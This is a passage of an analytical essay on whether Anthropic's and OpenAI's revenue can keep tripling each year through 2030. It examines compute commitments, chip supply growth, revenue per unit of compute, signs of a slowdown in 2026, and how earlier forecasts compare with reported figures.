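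Together, the two labs plan to spend roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2030. That is between the totals for the two slowing paths and less than a fifth of the $5.7 trillion they could spend if revenue tripled every year. This is some evidence that the labs don't expect tripling to last, but they still have time to order more for 2029 and 2030. Anthropic is still adding to its orders. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week, according to Rijo.

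### Ordering for the wrong curve

Data centres take a year or more to build, so a lab has to order most of its compute before it knows what its revenue will be. Suppose a lab with $100 million of revenue expects to triple it each year, and orders compute worth 60% of the revenue it expects. It orders $180 million of compute for the first year, when it expects $300 million of revenue, and $540 million for the second, when it expects $900 million. If revenue only doubles each year, to $200 million and then $400 million, the compute bill is 90% of revenue in the first year and 135% in the second.

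After t years, the bill as a share of revenue is:

60% × (planned growth factor / actual growth factor)^t

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for tripling, gets doubling | 90% | 135% | 203% |
| Plans for tripling, gets 50% growth | 120% | 240% | 480% |
| Plans for doubling, gets tripling | 40% | 27% | 18% |

A lab can survive an optimistic forecast much more easily if it has committed to compute for one year rather than two or three. If it could place a new order each year, it would start the second year from $200 million in revenue, expect $600 million, order $360 million of compute and take in $400 million. Its compute bill would again be 90% of revenue, instead of 135%.

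Suppose Anthropic starts with $81 billion of yearly revenue and orders enough compute for revenue to triple in each of two years, but revenue only doubles each year. If its other cash costs stay at 27% of revenue, it would lose about $27 billion in the first year and $201 billion in the second. Those losses would use up nearly all of the $147 billion of cash and credit it had in September, the roughly $59 billion its listing would raise at the middle of the price range, and the $26 billion from a separate share placement planned alongside the listing.

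Amodei discussed this risk in the February 2026 interview, when Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy more compute if it expected extremely powerful AI so soon. In Amodei's example, the tenfold growth Anthropic had seen until then would continue, taking its revenue to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If the company bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Being wrong by one year about the timing of growth would be enough to bankrupt it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) included this warning in its headline. The lab in Amodei's example spends all its expected revenue on compute, so it has less room for error than one spending 60%.

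A lab that orders too little compute can't meet customer demand. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a shortage could send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes. If the lab in the example plans for demand to double each year and it triples instead, the lab has two-thirds of the compute it needs after one year and less than half after two. It can move chips from training to serving customers, but that delays or weakens its next model. It can also rent compute at short notice, but that costs more. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, which contributed to an operating loss.

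Ordering too little compute looks like the worse mistake if average profit is the only concern. Parekh cites estimates that the Louisiana campus could bring in $1.3 billion a month if Anthropic used all of it to serve customers, while renting the chips would cost $200 million a month. On those figures, an extra block of capacity is worth ordering if there is more than a 15% chance of selling it all. These figures are probably too favourable, because a lab that sells much more AI may have to cut its prices and much of the compute goes to training.

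A lab also can't average its results over many attempts, because one large enough mistake would end the company. That helps explain why Anthropic, according to Amodei, plans to be able to pay its bills even in a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects actual growth to beat about nine times out of ten.

This caution also limits how closely compute can follow revenue. A lab that plans for slow growth will usually order less compute than it could have afforded. If revenue triples in both 2027 and 2028, the labs could afford $426 billion of compute in 2028, but they will have that much only if they order it well before the revenue arrives.

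## Whether revenue can grow faster than the supply of compute

Labs earn money by running AI models on chips, and the world's supply of AI computing power grows less than threefold a year. Revenue can therefore keep tripling each year only if labs take compute away from other users or earn more from each unit of it. Supporters of constant growth think labs can do this for years. People who expect a slowdown think labs will run out of compute to take over and competition will stop them from charging more per unit.

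### Compute and revenue per unit

A lab's revenue equals the compute it uses to serve customers times the revenue it earns from each unit of that compute. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

revenue growth = growth in compute serving customers × growth in revenue per unit of compute

A lab's revenue equals the amount of compute it uses to serve customers multiplied by its revenue per unit of that compute. This is true by definition, so it can't rule out any growth rate, but it shows what else has to happen for revenue to grow at a given rate. A lab gets more compute for customers if the world makes more, if the lab's share rises, or if the lab moves compute away from training. It earns more per unit if it raises prices, runs its models more efficiently, or sells more valuable work.

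Labs have limited room left to move compute from training to inference (running finished models). Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, according to Dwarkesh Patel's blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, and roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Shifting the rest would double OpenAI's inference compute once more but end training entirely. Patel thinks labs want to avoid even a partial shift, because it would amount to declaring that AI progress had stalled.

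### OpenAI's matching curves

In January 2026, Friar wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". The table lists Friar's figures for power and revenue alongside Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| End of year | Power | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt | H100-equivalents | Run rate per H100-equivalent |
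|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | 103,000 | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | 386,000 | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | 1,743,000 | $11,500 |

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt barely changed, but newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Its compute grew about 17-fold in two years while its revenue run rate grew tenfold, so all of its growth came from having more compute, and it earned about 40% less per unit of compute at the end.

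Friar went further and claimed that extra compute would have made revenue grow faster. The philosopher Toby Ord accepted the numbers but doubted that compute had caused the revenue. According to scaling laws, a developer must double training compute about 20 times to halve the measure of a model's error. Ord thought it would be a fluke if such a weak effect, combined with everything else that determines sales, made revenue rise exactly in proportion to compute. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. If so, ten times the compute in one year would not have brought in ten times the revenue.

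Ord's scaling-law argument is about how good the models are, so it applies less when a lab lacks the compute to serve everyone who wants to use them. Extra chips then let the lab serve proportionally more people with the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to have been short of compute in early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic making subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI starting to close its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding tool surged.

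Later results favour Ord, though. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI told investors that compute was "now a product constraint" and that its compute lead over Anthropic was widening. OpenAI's memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would have 3–4 gigawatts a year later. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue anyway. Even if Anthropic now has 5 gigawatts, a higher estimate than the memo's, its revenue run rate per gigawatt has risen from about $6 billion at the end of 2025 to $16 billion.

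OpenAI assumes no such increase in its own plans. It is planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to the memo, and it forecast $284 billion of revenue for that year. That is about $9.5 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than in 2023.

### Taking a larger share

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together 15–20%. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and models that anyone can download. The two labs can therefore outbid other users and, for a while, increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows.

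AI labs have been taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to the rival lab xAI, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

Epoch AI calculates that if labs started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply.

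In May, Epoch AI expected the labs' compute to quadruple again in 2026 and the world's to triple. If that was right, the labs' 4.3-fold revenue growth in 2026 breaks down as follows:

4.3 = 3 (world compute) × 1.33 (share of it) × 1.08 (revenue per unit)

Despite Anthropic's gains, the two labs together would then earn only about 8% more per unit of compute than they did a year ago. Their share would have risen to between 20% and 27%.

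### How fast supply grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of chips will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, because recent chips will make up most of it.

If the labs keep a constant share of world compute, their compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's does. For revenue to triple every year, revenue per unit of compute must then grow by a factor of 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, or 20% a year, which about doubles it over four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If revenue per unit of compute stays flat instead, the labs' share must about double, to between 41% and 55% at the end of 2030. Neither seems impossible, so supply growing 2.5-fold a year is only a modest obstacle to revenue tripling every year.

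The bigger risk to the constant-growth curve is that growth in the supply of compute will slow. Patel breaks a threefold yearly increase in compute into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from AI taking over production capacity that used to make chips for phones and other devices. AI already takes 60% of the output of one leading chip process, and Patel expects it to take 86% by the end of 2027. Once little capacity is left to take over, the other two factors give growth of only about 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2).

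The next table shows what each revenue curve requires from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 if the labs' share of world compute stays constant. The slowing-growth curve has 200% growth in 2027 and a persistence of 0.5.

| Yearly growth of world compute | Increase over four years | Revenue per unit, constant tripling | Revenue per unit, slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold throughout | 39-fold | rises 2.1-fold | falls 71% |
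| 2.5-fold in 2027, then 1.7-fold | 12-fold | rises 6.8-fold | falls 5% |

If the supply of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold, a shortage of chips can't explain revenue growth as slow as the slowing-growth curve. Customers would have to lose interest in buying more, or competition would have to push prices down sharply. If supply growth slows as Patel expects, the slowing-growth curve requires almost no change in revenue per unit of compute, while constant tripling requires a large increase even if the two labs use every AI chip in the world.

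Evidence that growth in supply has begun to slow is still weak. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

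Supply would be hard to speed up, however. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning and use, because larger projects need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, so one ordered in 2027 will contribute little before 2031. Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the labs soon, but that hasn't happened yet; OpenAI, for example, planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

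A shortage of loans is not the immediate limit on the supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, much of it arranged before the company's revenue began to grow rapidly. Broadcom or Google backs most of this debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without such backing, at 8.5% interest.

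Later, a lack of money could limit the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimates that once the labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, quadrupling their own compute each year would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double each year. Spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

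### Kokotajlo's objection to tenfold growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used the same arithmetic in early 2026 against Larsen's argument from tenfold growth. Anthropic's compute would only about triple each year, so its revenue per unit of compute would also have to roughly triple each year for revenue to grow tenfold in both 2027 and 2028. Anthropic had previously grown in large part by shifting compute towards customers. Kokotajlo thought it would now have to charge them more per unit of compute, which he saw as a reason to doubt the trend would continue.

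Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion. When another participant in the discussion pointed this out, Kokotajlo admitted surprise but stood by the argument.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that Kokotajlo was right about what tenfold growth required but too doubtful that it would happen. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier and spending on compute was 4.3 times as high, so revenue per dollar of compute tripled.

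Some of that gain disappeared in the third quarter, when revenue per dollar of compute fell by about 17%, largely because of Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts. The company kept growing despite a shortage of chips, but the shortage made that growth less profitable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

Profit margins on inference also show how hard it would be to triple revenue per dollar of compute again. Patel thinks Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 80% in 2026 on its Fable models. A dollar of inference compute brings in $1.67 at a 40% margin and $5 at 80%. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes a similar estimate, that Anthropic has earned up to $50 million per megawatt on compute costing $10–15 million.

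Tripling the $5 again would take a margin of 93%, and Patel finds margins in the mid-90s by the end of 2027 hard to believe. If supply keeps growing 2.5-fold, the constant-growth curve only requires the $5 to double in four years. That would take a 90% margin at today's compute prices, which is very high but less far-fetched. A lab could also double the $5 with a lower margin by using more of its compute for inference.

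### Better chips and falling prices

Revenue per unit of compute can rise without higher prices if the same compute does more work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 77% more agents.

This is possible because an AI agent is often limited by how fast chips can move data rather than how fast they can calculate. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters and the preceding text from memory. Faster memory and better connections between chips therefore help even if the chips calculate no faster.

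If the labs' capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year and they sold all of it, they could cut the price of agent work by 35% and still triple their revenue. But the 4.6-fold figure is one year's growth, and memory can't keep growing faster than calculation indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that the slower-growing of the two will determine how fast capacity grows in the long run, and estimates that this is calculation.

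Demand seems strong enough to use the extra capacity, at least for now. The same analysis found that the number of tokens AI models process was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. These estimates are rough, with demand at current prices anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Chip rental prices also suggest strong demand, since they rose 30–40% in the first part of 2026 instead of falling as chips aged.

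Compute could also become much more valuable. Patel calculates that an AI able to match a human software engineer while running on one H100 would make that chip worth over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its rental price. However, ten million such AIs might drive down the price of software engineering, and customers would pay the full amount only if no competitor offered something similar for less.

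Competition is already pushing prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or 3.4%. Cuts of that size every quarter would lower its prices by about 13% a year. The price of any given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A lab can maintain its revenue per unit of compute only by continually releasing models that customers will pay more for.

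OpenAI hasn't increased its revenue faster than its compute in 2026. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and expected its revenue to rise about 2.7-fold. Anthropic's success may therefore reflect its lead in coding agents more than what AI labs in general can charge.

Scarce compute also weakens the link between revenue and AI progress, because chip makers and cloud providers can raise their prices too. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about twice the usual short-term rate for chips. Suppose the labs triple their compute spending every year but can get only 2.5 times as much computing power each year. The price of computing then rises 20% a year, and the labs' computing power grows 39-fold in four years. Dean expected each dollar to buy 1.4 times as much computing every year, in which case the labs' computing power would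 grow 311-fold on the same revenue, about eight times as much.

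## Whether growth has already begun to slow

The labs' revenue grew more slowly in the second half of 2026 than in the first. But growth in the first half was so fast that it could slow a great deal and still more than triple revenue each year. People disagree about whether the current pace is above or below tripling each year, and recent figures support both views.

### The two labs together

| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly pace since the previous row |
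|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| Late 2026 | about $130 billion | 2.1- to 2.9-fold |

The figures up to August come from You and Bye. The latest pace is a range because the baseline combines OpenAI's run rate at the end of November with Anthropic's at the end of October. If the August figure is from mid-August, the pace is 2.9-fold measured to the end of October and 2.1-fold measured to the end of November. The higher figure is probably more accurate. OpenAI's run rate barely moved in those two months, so the combined run rate had already reached about $130 billion by the end of October, and that total excludes any growth at Anthropic in November.

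Annual growth has barely slowed. Combined revenue grew 4.6-fold in 2025 and has grown 4.3-fold in 2026, before counting Anthropic's last two months. Within 2026, however, growth did slow. The total was about $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye, nearly double the figure three months earlier. The next doubling took about four months. They warn against taking these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts in news reports are uncertain.

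The two labs' combined revenue is a fairer measure of growth than either lab's own, because customers switching between them can make one lab seem to grow quickly and the other slowly without changing the total. Switching may have had this effect in 2026. OpenAI's revenue jumped in the third quarter as Anthropic's growth slowed, and in October Anthropic's run rate jumped while OpenAI's stayed flat.

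But adding the labs together can also hide a slowdown. Combined growth can rise even if neither lab speeds up, because the faster-growing lab makes up more of the total each year. Suppose OpenAI had kept growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, the trends Epoch AI fitted in February 2026. Combined growth would then have risen from about 4.4-fold in 2025 to 5.4-fold in 2026, and revenue would end the year at $161 billion. Measured against those trends, the labs need a strong December to avoid a slowdown.

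Customers can also leave both labs. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that Meta and Microsoft, two important Anthropic customers, have begun to rely more on AI tools they built themselves. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has been gaining market share since its release in late November. Losses like these would slow the growth of the labs' revenue, and so of their compute budgets, even if global AI spending kept tripling.

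### Testing for a bend

On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies revenue by the same amount, constant growth is a straight line and a slowdown is a bend. Epoch AI tests for a bend by fitting the data twice, first with a single straight line and then with two straight segments that meet at whatever date fits best.

The bent line always fits at least as well, because it can be made straight. Epoch AI therefore compares the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

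BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L measures how probable the data are under the fit. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, a second growth rate and the date of the change. With a hypothetical 20 data points, the bent line is preferred only if it makes the data more than 20 times as probable as the straight line does.

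Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue growth slowed at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8-fold a year from March to the end of 2023 (90% interval 9.5 to 20), then 3.2-fold a year until August 2025 (interval 3.0 to 3.4). The intervals are far apart, so the slowdown is unlikely to be noise.

Both sides can cite this result. OpenAI's growth fell sharply after its first boom, as people who expect growth to slow would predict. But it then held steady for 19 months while revenue rose from $2 billion to $13 billion. If growth persistence were 0.5, growth would have dropped from 220% in 2024 to 110% in 2025, and no such drop occurred.

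The evidence of a slowdown was weaker for Anthropic. Epoch AI found that constant growth of tenfold a year fitted the company's run rate with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). It also found that a trend slowing to sevenfold a year from July 2025 fitted somewhat better, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1 in its favour. If that ratio already includes the BIC penalty for extra parameters, someone who started at even odds should be about 88% confident that growth has slowed.

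Growth may well have slowed in late 2025, as Epoch AI's test found, but the slowdown didn't last. Sevenfold growth a year would have raised Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46 billion by the end of October 2026, and tenfold growth would have raised it to about $61 billion. The actual figure was $81 billion. A test like this can only detect past changes in the growth rate, and the rate after a change is no more certain to continue than the rate before it.

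OpenAI's run rate in 2026 shows how quickly an apparent slowdown can reverse. If it had grown 3.4-fold a year from $20 billion at the end of 2025, it would have reached $37 billion in June, $50 billion in September and $61 billion in November. The leaked figures suggest it was about $29 billion in June, a fifth below that trend. It had caught up by the end of September, but was then flat for two months, which left it almost a fifth below the trend again. Anyone who concluded in June that growth had permanently slowed would have seemed wrong by October, and the same could happen to anyone who concludes that now.

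### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's recognised revenue shows the slowdown most clearly because it comes from the company's accounts. The table combines quarterly figures from Sacra and Ehsan. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus revenue for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Revenue added | Yearly growth at that pace |
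|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | 36-fold |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | 4.6-fold |

Revenue grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025. Growth was faster in the two quarters between, which coincided with the boom in coding agents. The rate it returned to was still well above tripling every year, and revenue was by then eight times as large.

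The fall in revenue added is a more worrying sign. A company growing at a constant percentage adds more revenue every quarter, whereas on an S-curve the revenue added peaks at the midpoint and then shrinks. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that this was the first quarter on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before.

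One such quarter could also be a lull between successful products. Cape Fear Advisors notes that models released in the six months to September earned over 80% of the quarter's revenue, so a disappointing release can hurt sales almost immediately. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown on disappointing releases, writing that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that its Fable model had problems with data retention, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also thought customers used less AI in the summer. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

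Anthropic also deliberately gave up some revenue. Huxiu reports that it restricted sales connected with distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Revenue would have grown 52% without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, assuming the same usage. But the price cuts are a poor reason to dismiss the slowdown, because competition, which pushes prices down, is one of the main reasons to expect growth to keep slowing.

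In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, published in mid-October, the former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget (2026) estimated Anthropic's monthly revenue from news reports. He concluded that it had barely grown from July to September, which the quarterly total did not show. Figures published since then mostly support this. The run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, or 9% in two months. At that pace it would grow only 1.7-fold in a year.

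The run rate rose much faster in October, by 14% in a single month. From the end of July to the end of October, it rose to $81 billion, a pace of 2.4-fold a year. (Sacra's earlier estimate of $80 billion for October gives 2.3-fold.) Anthropic's growth can therefore appear much slower or much faster than a tripling each year, depending on the months chosen.

Even the three-month pace is uncertain, because the $65 billion figure for July comes from news reports and the company hasn't confirmed it. Growth since then was 2.9-fold a year if the true figure was $62 billion and 2.0-fold if it was $68 billion, both within 5% of the reported figure.

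### Why OpenAI seems to be both booming and flat

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its run rate stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. These figures are consistent because quarterly growth compares revenue in July to September with revenue in April to June, so it doesn't include the flat months that followed.

*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding the money from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. A change in how much customers use its models therefore affects the run rate quickly but takes months to appear fully in quarterly revenue.

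This delay will probably make OpenAI's next quarter look better than it is. If its run rate stays at $50 billion until the end of December, it will take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. The press could then report growth of 25%, equal to 2.4-fold a year, for a quarter in which the run rate didn't grow. The stall would not show up until the first quarter of 2027, when revenue would again be $12.5 billion.

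Landymore reports that customers haven't increased their spending since September, and that insiders blame the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. If they are right, a better model could restart growth, as newer models did in the third quarter. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in that quarter. A doubling followed by two flat months looks more like growth in bursts than a steady slowdown, although the bursts could still get smaller.

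For Anthropic, the same delay makes another fall in quarterly growth very likely. To grow 47% again, it would need revenue of $24.9 billion in the fourth quarter. October's run rate was $81 billion, so November's and December's would have to average about $109 billion. If Anthropic keeps adding $10 billion of run rate each month, it will take in about $22.8 billion, 34% more than in the third quarter. That is still slightly above the 32% a quarter needed to triple revenue in a year.

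On those assumptions, the two labs would together book about $35 billion in the fourth quarter, up 31% from $27 billion in the third. That is almost exactly the pace needed to triple revenue in a year. But their combined run rate would grow more slowly, from $121 billion at the end of September to $151 billion at the end of December, a pace of 2.4-fold a year.

Whether the labs kept up an annual tripling pace in the fourth quarter depends mainly on whether Anthropic meets a target it has reportedly given investors. According to Huxiu, Reuters quoted people at an investor meeting as saying the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. With OpenAI at $50 billion, the total would be $160 billion. Growing from September's level at an annual tripling pace requires $159 billion by then, while an annual doubling pace requires $144 billion. Anthropic would have to grow 17%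 a month in November and December to reach its target, faster than it grew in October.

### What 2027 would show

The next table starts from the $130 billion baseline and assumes a constant growth rate through 2027. The middle column uses 167%, the rate implied by the labs' 2026 growth and a persistence of 0.5.

| End of | Tripling | 167% growth | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | $171 billion | $166 billion | $155 billion |
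| June 2027 | $225 billion | $212 billion | $184 billion |
| September 2027 | $296 billion | $271 billion | $219 billion |
| December 2027 | $390 billion | $347 billion | $260 billion |

In March, the tripling and doubling paths are only $16 billion apart, less than the $20 billion gap between OpenAI's gross and net run rates. A change in how one lab counts its sales could hide the difference between the two paths or create a false one.

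The amounts in the table are also useful only if the baseline is right. If combined revenue ends 2026 at $150 billion, annual doubling would put it at $178 billion in March, above the table's figure for tripling. Dividing each new figure by the actual total at the end of December is safer. Annual tripling would give a ratio of 1.32 in March and 1.73 in June, while annual doubling would give 1.19 and 1.41.

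### How soon anyone could tell

Suppose revenue will either double or triple in 2027, and a forecaster picks whichever path is closer to the reported figures. The next table gives the chance of picking the wrong path if each combined figure is typically off by 5% or 10%. Both error sizes are assumptions, but they seem realistic for a total that relies partly on leaks.

| Figures up to | 5% errors | 10% errors |
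|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 24% | 36% |
| June 2027 | 8% | 24% |
| September 2027 | 2% | 14% |
| December 2027 | 0.2% | 8% |

Forecasters will therefore learn very little from the first quarter of 2027 alone. They could be reasonably confident about whether growth has slowed by the end of June if the figures are fairly accurate, but would need most of the year if they are poor. The figures should improve, because Anthropic now has to publish its accounts every quarter. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Forlini, and would then have to do the same.

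These percentages allow only for errors in the figures. Growth itself also comes in bursts, so a forecaster with perfect figures for the first half of 2027 could still misjudge the second half. Anthropic's run rate grew 9% over August and September combined, then 14% in October. Its accounts will record such swings accurately, but forecasters won't be able to tell from them which pace will last. If a successful model were released in May, a slowing market could appear to be tripling until the autumn.

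A milder slowdown would take longer to detect. At 167% growth, half the labs' 2026 rate, revenue in June 2027 would be only 6% below the tripling path. Even at the end of December, a forecaster with 5% errors would have about a 20% chance of confusing the two paths. By the summer, the evidence could therefore rule out a doubling without showing whether growth was slowing.

Cape Fear Advisors reached a similar view about Anthropic alone. It calculated that the company's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and at least $193 billion at any of the eight growth rates it measured from the company's filing. It thought the starting level of revenue would be clear after two more quarters, but the growth rate after that would take years to determine. The lower figure already looks too pessimistic, because at October's run rate Anthropic would earn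 $81 billion in a year without growing any further.

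## How earlier projections have turned out

Most revenue forecasts published between late 2024 and early 2026 were too low, especially for Anthropic. The few published since August 2026 look too high.

### AI 2027's $50 billion

In April 2025, Dean predicted that the leading lab would reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the AI 2027 scenario's figure as $55 billion, about three times the $18 billion of a year earlier. Anthropic became the leading lab and passed both figures by the end of July. By the end of October, its run rate was $81 billion.

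The forecast was closer for OpenAI, the company Dean had based it on. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and about $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

Dean also forecast yearly revenue of $14 billion for 2025 and $45 billion for 2026. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and is on track for about $35 billion in 2026. If Anthropic keeps adding $10 billion of run rate a month, it will take in about $56 billion in 2026, about 25% more than the yearly forecast. Its run rate has already exceeded the run-rate forecast by more than 60%, however.

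The two margins differ because Dean's two figures for 2026 are inconsistent. A lab that earns $45 billion in a year while growing 3.2-fold ends that year with a run rate of about $76 billion, not $50 billion.

Revenue beat the forecast even though AI progress was slower than the scenario predicted. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It raised that estimate to 70–90% in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). One of the graders commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than at the first grading.

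Customers have therefore paid more for a given level of AI than the scenario projected. This makes fast revenue growth more plausible, but it weakens the case for using revenue to measure AI progress.

### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends in which revenue grew 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic. It projected that the two lines would cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date from February 2026 to April 2027. Using the slower, sevenfold trend in Anthropic's recent figures moved the crossing to December.

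Anthropic's annualized revenue overtook OpenAI's by early April. According to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year, and a week later Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion. This was about four months before Epoch AI's central projected date and eight months before the date projected under a slowdown.

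Epoch AI's trend was nearly right for OpenAI, whose run rate was over $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye. Its trend for Anthropic was too low, even though it assumed tenfold growth a year. It predicted $43 billion by the end of July, but Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion, about 50% more.

Accounting may partly explain why Anthropic passed OpenAI earlier than Epoch AI projected. Applying Anthropic's gross method to OpenAI raises OpenAI's September run rate by about 40%. The same adjustment in April would have put OpenAI at about $34 billion, still ahead of Anthropic. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the company's July run rate at $40 billion, which the adjustment would raise to $56 billion, well behind Anthropic. With both companies' revenue counted the same way, Anthropic may have taken the lead between April and July, which is closer to Epoch AI's projected date.

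### Company plans and targets

Both labs planned for slower growth in 2026. OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth and Anthropic for fourfold or less, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) lists revenue goals of $30 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Anthropic. In it, Timothy B. Lee gave an 80% chance that both would meet them.

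Anthropic booked more than its $15 billion goal in the third quarter alone. OpenAI should also beat its goal, though by far less. Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Adding $10 billion for the third quarter, and $12.5 billion for the fourth if its run rate stays flat, brings the year's total to $34.9 billion.

| Yearly revenue | Growth assumed | Forecast or goal | Actual or likely | Ratio |
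|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, leading lab in 2025 | 3.5-fold | $14 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI) | 0.9 |
| Dean, leading lab in 2026 | 3.2-fold | $45 billion | about $56 billion (Anthropic) | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's goal for 2026 | 2.2-fold | $30 billion | about $35 billion | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's goal for 2026 | 3.2-fold | $15 billion | about $56 billion | 3.7 |

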